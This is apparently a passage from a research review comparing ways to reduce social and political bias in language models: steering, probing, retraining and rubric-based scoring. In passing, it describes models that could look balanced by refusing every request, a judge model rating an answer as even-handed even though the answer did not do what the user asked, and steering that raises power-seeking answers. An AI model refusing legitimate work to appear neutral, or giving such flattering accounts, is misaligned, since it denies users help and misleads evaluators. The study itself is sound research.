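| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 points |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 points |

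The feature for awareness of gender bias made the model more biased and affected age bias more than gender bias. Anthropic notes that a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, which may not match its effect on answers. This feature might make the model pay more attention to group membership in general, which would explain the effect on age. The abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did, so selecting a feature by its label can mean picking the wrong one.

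Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", did better, tending to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the factor for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature lowered accuracy slightly. These features may simply make the model more hesitant, which would improve its score on questions with no definite answer even if its stereotyped associations remained.

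The political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic treats as neutral. But a model that picked at random between two answers would also reach 50%, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model became more balanced.

Prompting had similar side effects. Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested five prompts on each topic in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. Changing the prompt from general support for abortion rights to general opposition raised anti-abortion answers from 12.8% to 83.0%, and anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%. The immigration shift was 50% as large as the abortion shift, compared with 43% when steering the abortion feature. With prompts that expressed strong support or opposition, it was 14% as large. Neither method was clearly more selective, and the size of prompting's side effect depended heavily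 on the wording.

### Does the direction matter?

Steering could reduce a bias merely by disturbing the model's activations. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It studied four kinds of error: stereotyping, misjudging probabilities, being influenced by how information is presented, and preferring the first option in a list.

Huang and colleagues looked for a direction for each kind of error by comparing prompts that encouraged the error with prompts that discouraged it. In their first design, only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction to think carefully. Probes could distinguish the prompts with over 99% accuracy even at the earliest layer, so the probes were probably detecting the instruction. The researchers then put an instruction in both prompts. For stereotypes, one instruction described demographic information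 as a useful cue and the other described it as unreliable.

The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that the models represent the biases linearly. But the two instructions differed in wording. For errors of judgement, accuracy averaged 99.8% over all 80 layers, so it must have been high in the earliest layers too. By the researchers' reasoning, this suggests that the probes were still detecting the instructions' wording.

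Subtracting the directions while the models ran lowered the bias scores by 26–32% at the best settings. The researchers compared the directions with 100 random ones at a fixed strength to check whether they mattered. The table shows the change in the stereotype score.

| Model | Learned direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.118 | −0.100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.119 | −0.114 |

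The learned and random directions did not differ significantly in any of the eight comparisons (two models, four kinds of error), and the random directions worked slightly better in three. Directions learned for one kind of error also worked almost as well on the others. Huang and colleagues argue that the learned directions still had a small advantage on average, but most of the improvement seems to have come from disturbing the activations in any way.

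They also found that the directions in the two models were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01. Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so we would expect a cosine near zero even if their representations had the same structure. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that each model represents bias in its own way.

Steering can reduce a model's general ability, and tests at low strength can understate the loss. At a strength of 0.1, steering changed Llama's average accuracy on 25 benchmarks by less than a point, but it lowered the bias scores by only 0.05 to 0.09. The largest reductions in bias in that model needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In Qwen, correcting errors of judgement lowered average accuracy by 19.0 points, and correcting the influence of presentation lowered it by 10.8 points. Correcting stereotypes, at a strength of 0.1, lowered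 it by only 0.3 points.

In a preliminary test with ten easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5. A model this impaired might give fewer stereotyped answers only because it often fails to answer coherently.

### Side effects that averages hide

Several newer benchmarks test for side effects directly. *SteeringControl* (2025) measures the steered behaviour separately from behaviours that may change with it, and finds that both the intended effects and the side effects vary by model. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) finds that steering can make a model less safe in ways that show up in robustness tests but not in the usual checks. Some methods, however, reduce bias and improve ability together. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), combining several steering vectors gave better results than single vectors on tests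 of both bias (BBQ) and knowledge (MMLU) in three models.

Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested steering meant to reduce stereotyping in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a side effect that an overall bias score can hide. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations vary less evenly across directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. If this is right, a steering vector tested on a base model could behave differently in the chat model built from it.

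Steering can also move individual cases the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about personality and assistant behaviour. Each question had one answer that matched a trait and one that didn't. Braun made a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between the two answers over 250 questions, then added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions.

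Steering made the matching answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. These opposite effects suggest that the weights in the formula for the decision margin vary between inputs. A correction could therefore make hiring decisions fairer on average but less fair for some applicants.

Two properties of the activations predicted which traits were easier to steer. One is how closely the differences for individual questions align with their average. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarities are only 0.32, so the average represents neither question well.

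The other property is how well the vector separates the activations for matching and non-matching answers:

d′ = |difference between the two average projections| / √(average variance of the projections)

Steering was more reliable when d′ was high. Developers can calculate both quantities before they steer. Rewriting the training examples helped little. Braun tried seven versions, which produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but with every version, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of questions. The results come from a small, older model, and most of the traits tested weren't social biases.

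### Steering along a curve

If a single direction doesn't suit every input, the direction could depend on where an activation starts. Raval and colleagues do this by steering along a curve, in four steps:

1. Convert activations to new coordinates based on products of the original numbers, using a method called polynomial kernel PCA.
2. In these coordinates, move the activation in a straight line from the average for one behaviour toward the average for the other.
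3. Convert the result back to an ordinary activation, which is only possible approximately.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates left out.

For example, suppose one new coordinate is the square of an original number. Raising that coordinate from 1 to 4 increases an activation of 1 to 2, but decreases an activation of −1 to −2.

The researchers compared steering along the curve with steering along a straight line, the mean difference, in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. On multiple-choice questions, the curve had a larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight line. In Phi, it raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1.

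In open-ended writing, where another model rated traits such as humour and rudeness, curved steering did better than straight-line steering in three of eight comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. It raised the rudeness rating by 100 points in Phi, compared with 61 for straight-line steering, but by only 26 in Llama, compared with 86. These results concern the strength of the intended effect and don't include social biases, so they leave open whether curved steering would cause fewer side effects when correcting a social bias.

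### Steering only as far as necessary

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to limit side effects by steering less. Their method, ConVA, makes a model express one of Schwartz's ten values by changing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

Finding a direction for a value starts with GPT-4o writing texts that express it. GPT-4o then rewrites each text to express the opposite, keeping the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. Without this step, words such as "financial" and "digital" were frequent only in the examples for "security", so a probe could learn the topic instead of the value. At each layer, a linear probe with weights w and constant b then separates the two sets of texts, and the direction v is w scaled to length one.

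When someone uses the model, a separate classifier, the gate, decides whether the prompt concerns the value. If it does, ConVA moves each activation x along v just far enough for the probe to give the value a chosen probability p:

shift = (log [p / (1 − p)] − (w·x + b)) / ‖w‖

Suppose w has length 2 and p is 0.9, so the required log-odds are 2.20. An activation with log-odds of −1 moves by 1.60, one with 1.5 moves by 0.35, and one already above 2.20 does not move. Steering with a fixed strength would move all three by the same amount. ConVA applies its variable shift at most layers but skips the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

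Three people judged answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Depending on the judge, 79–87% of answers expressed the intended value with ConVA, compared with 47–52% with a fixed steering vector and 30–43% with a prompt. At least 99% of the answers with ConVA were fluent, compared with about 86% with the fixed vector. ConVA also worked when the prompt included an instruction to violate the value. In automated tests, it did better than fine-tuning with as much data or more.

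ConVA preserves general ability because its gate mostly leaves unrelated questions unsteered. On four MMLU subjects, accuracy was 47.6% without steering, 45.5% with ConVA, and 27.2% with ConVA but no gate, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Jin and colleagues also found that the directions for related values tended to be similar, as Schwartz's theory predicts. However, the directions for security and self-direction were also similar, although the theory treats these values as opposed. Steering toward security might therefore also make the model favour self-direction. The tests wouldn't detect this side effect because they measured only success on the target value, and the gate wouldn't prevent it when a prompt concerns both values.

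### Retraining for political consistency

Retraining changes the weights, so the correction no longer depends on editing activations. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, retrained a model to treat opposing political topics alike.

Their test has 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model argues for and against each topic. One score, sentiment consistency, measures how similar the tone and framing are within a pair. The other, which they call helpfulness consistency, is the average helpfulness of the answers. The test needs both scores because a model could treat the sides equally by refusing every request, or be helpful by writing whatever propaganda a user wants.

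The training method, Political Consistency Training, works as follows:

1. For each topic used to train consistent framing, a model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer as reference points.
2. The model in training answers prompts about political topics.
3. On about 500 prompts, a judge model places each answer between the two reference points and also rates its helpfulness. The reward is highest for helpful answers near the middle.
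4. On another 500 or so prompts, the judge rates only helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

In the third step, the reward is a score for balance multiplied by a score for helpfulness. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while a slanted but useful answer scores 0.2 and 0.7. The useful answer gets the higher reward, 0.14 to 0, whereas the refusal would get the higher reward, 1 to 0.9, if the scores were added.

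Training Qwen3 14B this way raised its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in training and GPT-5.5 was the judge in the final test, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge that gave the rewards. The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on a separate test, with different prompts, of whether a model helps both political sides equally.

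Prompting didn't correct bias without a side effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness fell at about the same rate.

The training also changed judgements that it didn't target. In forced choices between outcomes for different groups, the original Qwen model valued the lives of every non-White group less than those of White people. After training, all four of those groups were much closer to equal value. By the standard of equal worth, this side effect reduced another bias. The model's preferences between policy proposals also moved toward the political centre.

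In a summary of its research, CAIS (2026) says that training can reduce political bias without changing what a model believes. The shift in policy preferences makes that doubtful, at least if we count those preferences as evidence of belief. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the standard used to judge it, and Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

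If the left-leaning reference answers are more extreme than the right-leaning ones, their midpoint is too far left, and the model learns to treat that slant as balanced. The researchers checked for this imbalance, but a model wrote all the reference answers, and the topics come mainly from American politics.

These tests all measured behaviour, so they don't show whether training separated political directions from "good" or taught the model to write balanced answers despite the association. Measuring Kozlowski and colleagues' semantic axes before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

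### Scoring applicants on stated criteria

Developers can also change what a decision model receives as input. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies models that learn to rate applicants from past human ratings. If those ratings favour men, a model that can detect gender from its input can reproduce the bias.

They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had rated from 4 to 20. They treated these ratings as correct and then added an artificial bias, raising men's ratings by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They converted the application documents into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and trained a linear model to predict the biased ratings from the vectors.

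To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application and compared the predictions. If the added bias depends only on gender, the expected difference is

bias = original bias + 2b × (P(male | male version) − P(male | female version))

The probabilities describe how confidently one can infer from the vector that the applicant is male. They differed by 0.91 on average, so a one-point bias in the ratings (b = 1) adds about 1.8 points to the gap between versions. At b = 2.5, almost no women were in the top 20% of applicants.

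The original bias was −0.64, so the model slightly favoured women even when it was trained on the unaltered ratings. Isley and colleagues suggest that the vectors left out some relevant qualities correlated with gender, and that the model used gender in their place. They show that for a linear model, the bias equals the dot product of its weights and the average change in the vector between the two versions. The effect of steering on a decision margin is calculated in the same way.

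Their solution is to replace the vectors with scores on stated criteria. With admissions staff, they defined 396 measures of factors such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models from the GPT-5 series scored every application on these measures, and they trained a new linear model to predict the ratings from the scores alone.

They also checked how much gender information each kind of input contained. The table gives the AUC for predicting gender, where 50% is chance.

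| Input | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| Vectors from the full documents | 99.6% |
| Vectors after removing names, pronouns and similar clues | 81.3% |
| Scores on stated criteria | 61.7% |

With the scores, the difference between the male and female versions was close to zero at every level of added bias. This method also admitted the most women and the applicants with the highest original ratings. Removing correlations with gender from the vectors, a form of erasure, left moderate bias and selected applicants with lower ratings. One likely reason is that erasure pushes selection rates toward equality even when qualifications differ.

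The scores can't correct a bias in the criteria themselves. When Isley and colleagues added a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, the new model still treated the male and female versions alike, but it learned to favour those subjects and selected weaker applicants. The method also depends on the original ratings being fair, because they define the correct result. It checks the input to the final decision but doesn't show how the language models that assign the scores represent gender.

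### How the methods compare

Most of these studies used different models and corrected different biases, so we can't rank the methods from their results. The results do show how the methods differ in what they require and what else they change. The table leaves out the correction that Karvonen and Marks used in hiring, which reduced the gaps between groups but also changed how many people got interviews.

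| Method | What it needs | What it achieved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Control of the prompt | Shifted anti-abortion answers by up to 70 points (Durmus and colleagues) | Anti-immigration answers shifted by 35 points; an even-handedness prompt made answers less helpful (Phan and colleagues) |
| Steering with a fixed strength | Access to activations, plus contrasting examples or a sparse autoencoder | Two features lowered bias in nine categories (Anthropic) | Other features changed unrelated biases; average accuracy fell by up to 19 points in Qwen (Huang and colleagues) |
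| Steering with a gate | Access to activations, about 100 pairs of texts per value, and a classifier for prompts | Expressed the intended value in 79–87% of answers (Jin and colleagues) | Knowledge scores fell by 2 points; effects on other values are unknown |
| Retraining | Access to weights, about 1,000 prompts and a judge model | Raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% (Phan and colleagues) | Policy preferences moved toward the centre, and the values placed on lives of different racial groups became more equal |
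| Scoring on stated criteria | Expert criteria, a language model to apply them, and past ratings | Nearly removed the gap between male and female versions (Isley and colleagues) | Admitted more women than the alternatives; biases about the criteria themselves remained |

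## What would an unbiased concept space be?

Every bias correction moves a model toward some standard, such as equal interview rates or a midpoint between political views, but researchers often don't say which one. At least five standards are common, and they require different geometries even for the same pair of words.

### Five standards for "nurse" and "woman"

USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?* uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for 2025 to report that women make up about 87% of registered nurses in the United States, compared with 47% of all workers. A working woman is therefore about 7.5 times as likely as a working man to be a registered nurse (0.87/0.47 divided by 0.13/0.53).

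In word2vec, the product w·(she − he) for "nurse" is the logarithm of a ratio like this one, calculated from text. The table shows the value each standard would require. The figure for the training text uses the invented ratio of 4 from the earlier example, and the figure for human ratings assumes a panel whose average guess is that 95% of nurses are women.

| Standard | Required w·(she − he) | Implied share of women among nurses |
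|---|---|---|
| No association between group and trait | 0 | 47% |
| Agreement with current statistics | 2.02 | 87% |
| Agreement with the training text | 1.39 | 78% |
| Agreement with human ratings | 3.06 | 95% |
| Equal outcomes in a decision | depends on the decision | any |

If a concept space had no association between occupation and gender, knowing that someone is a nurse would give no information about their gender, so the implied share of women among nurses would be the same as among all workers. Hard debiasing applies this standard, which makes the space wrong about the workforce.

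Current statistics seem more objective, but a developer still has to choose the population and the date. For example, a developer could use nurse practitioners, 91% of whom are women, or full-time registered nurses in 2000, about 91% of whom were women. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series counted 1,592,000 registered nurses that year, and its series for men counted 143,000.

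Comparing a concept space with its training text can show whether training distorted what was in the text. By this standard, the Wikipedia embedding was biased because it exaggerated how gendered "nurse" was. But a space that perfectly reproduced hostile text would count as unbiased. Human ratings are a good standard when people can separate the qualities in question, as they did with grammar and morality. For nurses, the ratings may contain the same stereotype the developer wants to remove.

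Requiring equal outcomes restricts how a system makes decisions more than it restricts the concept space. Suppose a hiring system scores applicants by the dot product of their vectors with the vector for "nurse", and changing a man's name to a woman's adds (she − he) to the applicant's vector. If the score is the log-odds of an interview, then in the statistically accurate space, a man with a 50% chance would have an 88% chance under a woman's name. This system would treat both names alike only with a value of 0. A system that scored only qualifications, using weights at a right angle to the gender direction, could treat them alike with any value in the table.

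### Is there an answer without a norm?

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the word "debiasing" wrongly suggests a state of being unbiased that doesn't depend on norms or context. They distinguish three ways in which a generalisation about a group can be objectionable:

- It can be false. A model that uses female pronouns for nurses 95% of the time is inaccurate if 85% of nurses are women, the older American figure they use.
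- It can be true but fragile. A model that matches the 85% is accurate, but the figure depends on social conditions and may not hold in other circumstances.
- It can be true and robust but unfair to use. Women are shorter than men on average, but a coach who rejects a woman from a basketball team for that reason, without considering how well she plays, treats her unfairly.

Better data would correct the false generalisation but not the other two. Whether to change those depends on what the model is for and on a moral or social judgement.

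Rudolph and colleagues compare this judgement to conceptual engineering, the philosophical project of improving our concepts. Astronomers did this when they redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, as did activists when they extended the concept of rape to include rape by a spouse. Conceptual engineering involves describing a concept as people use it, deciding what it should be, and trying to get people to adopt the new version.

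Redefining a concept may not remove its bias, because people also associate the concept with typical features. Someone who accepts that a man can be a nurse may still picture nurses as women and mistake a male nurse for a doctor. A language model's probabilities also weight typical features, so changing them is like revising this picture. The main debiasing methods that Rudolph and colleagues review all require someone to choose which groups to protect or to write rules for human raters, so developers can't avoid deciding what the concept should be.

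The comparison is weaker as a prediction about people. Rudolph and colleagues accept that changing a model's outputs doesn't automatically change anyone's concepts. They expect some influence because media representations affect how people think, but they have no direct evidence that language models do the same. Their argument also shows only that every standard needs justification, not that all standards are equally good.

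The best reply is that people often agree on the norm for a particular decision. If two applications for a nursing job differ only in the name, they should get the same answer, because the name is irrelevant to the job. People can accept this even if they disagree about how close "nurse" should be to "woman". The norm rules out bias in either direction, including the preference for women and Black candidates found in several hiring studies. Rudolph and colleagues could agree, since equal treatment is itself a norm, so the reply limits the practical importance of their argument without refuting it.

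The standard becomes less clear when applicants differ. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have a licence the job requires, and the employer interviews exactly those people. Identical applications get identical answers, but the women's interview rate is 67% of the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, the employer would then have to show that the requirement is relevant to the job. Equal treatment and equal selection rates are therefore different standards, though people call both fairness.

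### Should a model be blind to groups or aware of them?

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model often shouldn't ignore group membership, even if identical applications should get identical answers. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treated ignoring groups as the ideal.

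They created eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that call for treating them the same. Their first measure, difference awareness, is the share of the questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. The second, contextual awareness, is

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where groups should be treated the same)

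A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, on contextual awareness. A model that always distinguished between groups, and always picked the right group when a distinction was called for, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness. They could even change a model's answer about whether women were over-represented in an occupation from a correct yes to an incorrect no. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

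A low score isn't always a failure, because the correct answers in four of the benchmarks depend on values. In one, the answer marked correct supports extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations where they are under-represented. Opponents of affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose the benchmarks that fit their values.

The case for awareness is less controversial in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite Zink and colleagues (2024), who found that models can be worse at correcting for racial disparities when they ignore race. This can happen when the quality of medical records differs between groups. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in each of two groups have a family history of a disease, but doctors recorded all 20 cases in group A and only 10 in group B. Among patients with no recorded history, the true rate is 0% in A and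 11% in B (10 of 90). A model that ignores group would assign 6% to all of these patients (10 of 170), which underestimates the risk for those in B.

Detecting discrimination also requires information about social groups. A model can't recognise a stereotype about women and shopping unless it represents the association, and an auditor can't compare how a model treats two groups without knowing who belongs to each.

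Blindness has advantages too. It protects people from arbitrary discrimination, and it is easy to test by changing the group and checking whether the answer changes. Awareness requires a judgement about every context, and a wrong judgement can itself be discriminatory. Wang and colleagues note that American law has recently moved toward blindness, although they argue that this doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take groups into account.

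Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can judge when to treat groups differently but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a situation justified different treatment before answering the question. Of the five prompting methods tested, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

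Some of the improvement may come from models making more distinctions of every kind. Llama 3 8B judged that different treatment was justified in at least 98.9% of situations in every benchmark, although the correct share was 50%. On two of the four benchmarks, replacing the models' judgements with the correct ones, or with the opposite ones, made little difference to the final answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the neurons involved. Switching off those associated with group differences lowered performance on questions that called for a distinction by 17% on average. Switching off those associated with equal treatment lowered performance on the other questions by 35%. Switching off random neurons had much smaller effects. But the researchers identified the neurons by changing one label in the prompt, so they may respond more to the label than to a principle of fairness.

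A model can represent gender in its concept space without using it in a particular decision. An employer could set gender to a neutral value while the model assesses applicants, and a hospital could leave the same model's gender direction unchanged. Permanently erasing gender from the model would prevent the hospital from using it. But if the direction is kept, the model might use it in other decisions where nobody has checked for bias.

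### What does political neutrality mean?

Politics has no equivalent of two identical résumés, because opposing views differ in content. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a moderate view is also a political position, and that staying out of a dispute favours the stronger side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all be achieved together. For example, a model that argues equally well for a famous candidate and an unknown one follows a neutral procedure, but the unknown candidate may gain more votes from it. Both papers conclude that a model can still be more or less neutral.

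Developers also have to decide what to be neutral about. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that humans are warming the climate, and another asks for an essay arguing that they aren't. If developers want equal tone, the model must treat both users with the same respect. If they want equal helpfulness, it must argue both essays equally well. If they want fidelity to evidence, it must point out that the evidence contradicts the second essay, which makes the answer less useful to a user who wanted a persuasive essay.

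Political Consistency Training rewards helpfulness as well as balance so that refusals don't count as neutral, but automated judges don't always notice when an answer is unhelpful. Anthropic tests its models with pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

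OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It penalises a model for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more than the other, or refusing without a valid reason. These criteria concern tone and helpfulness, and none directly measures whether the answer is true. Evidence still matters indirectly, because the test requires balanced coverage only where several viewpoints are legitimate, and someone has to decide which ones are. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting all sides equally can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones.

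Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) states that political answers should be accurate and balanced. These aims can conflict. Suppose the evidence supports seven of ten factual claims popular with one party and four of ten popular with the other. A model that judged all twenty correctly would fail a test that required it to endorse the same number of claims from each party. It would have to misjudge at least three claims to pass.

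Following the evidence doesn't settle disputes about values, such as how much inequality is acceptable. When experts disagree about the facts, a developer also has to choose which sources to trust, and that choice can introduce a slant. It seems reasonable to put evidence first on factual questions and to treat each side with the same tone and helpfulness on questions of value. But many political questions involve both. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on its effect on employment and on how one weighs higher pay against lost jobs.

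These meanings also concern different parts of the concept space. Equal tone might require "liberal" and "conservative" to be equally close to "good", while fidelity depends on where each claim lies along a truth direction. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B came close to meeting the first requirement but still leaned to one side on particular claims.

### Who sets the standard?

Developers mostly set their own standards for political bias. OpenAI based its test on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and used one of its own models as the judge. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025), but it still had to choose one to build its test.

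Governments influence these choices too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against what it called "woke AI". Rudolph and colleagues worry about concentrated control, because only a few institutions can afford to train the largest models, and their choices could influence the concepts of very many people.

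A developer could make its choices easier to judge by disclosing them. For "nurse", it could state that it aimed to match American employment in 2025, explain why, and report how far the model is from that target and from the other four standards. A reader who wants no association could then see how much of one remains.

To check a company's test for political bias, outsiders need the prompts, the judge's full instructions and examples of which viewpoints count as legitimate. OpenAI's post defines its five criteria and gives sample prompts, but includes only a simplified version of the judge's instructions. Fortune reported that Anthropic released its automated method, which should make it easier for others to test the company's choices.

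For hiring, Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose checking a job advert's vocabulary before publication, running the model on profiles that differ only in gender or race, and comparing the results with the four-fifths threshold. Records of these checks could also help a provider meet the EU AI Act's documentation requirements for recruitment systems, which the Act classes as high-risk. A developer who edits activations to correct a bias should also report how many decisions changed and in which direction, because a correction can close the gap between groups by rejecting more people from one of them.
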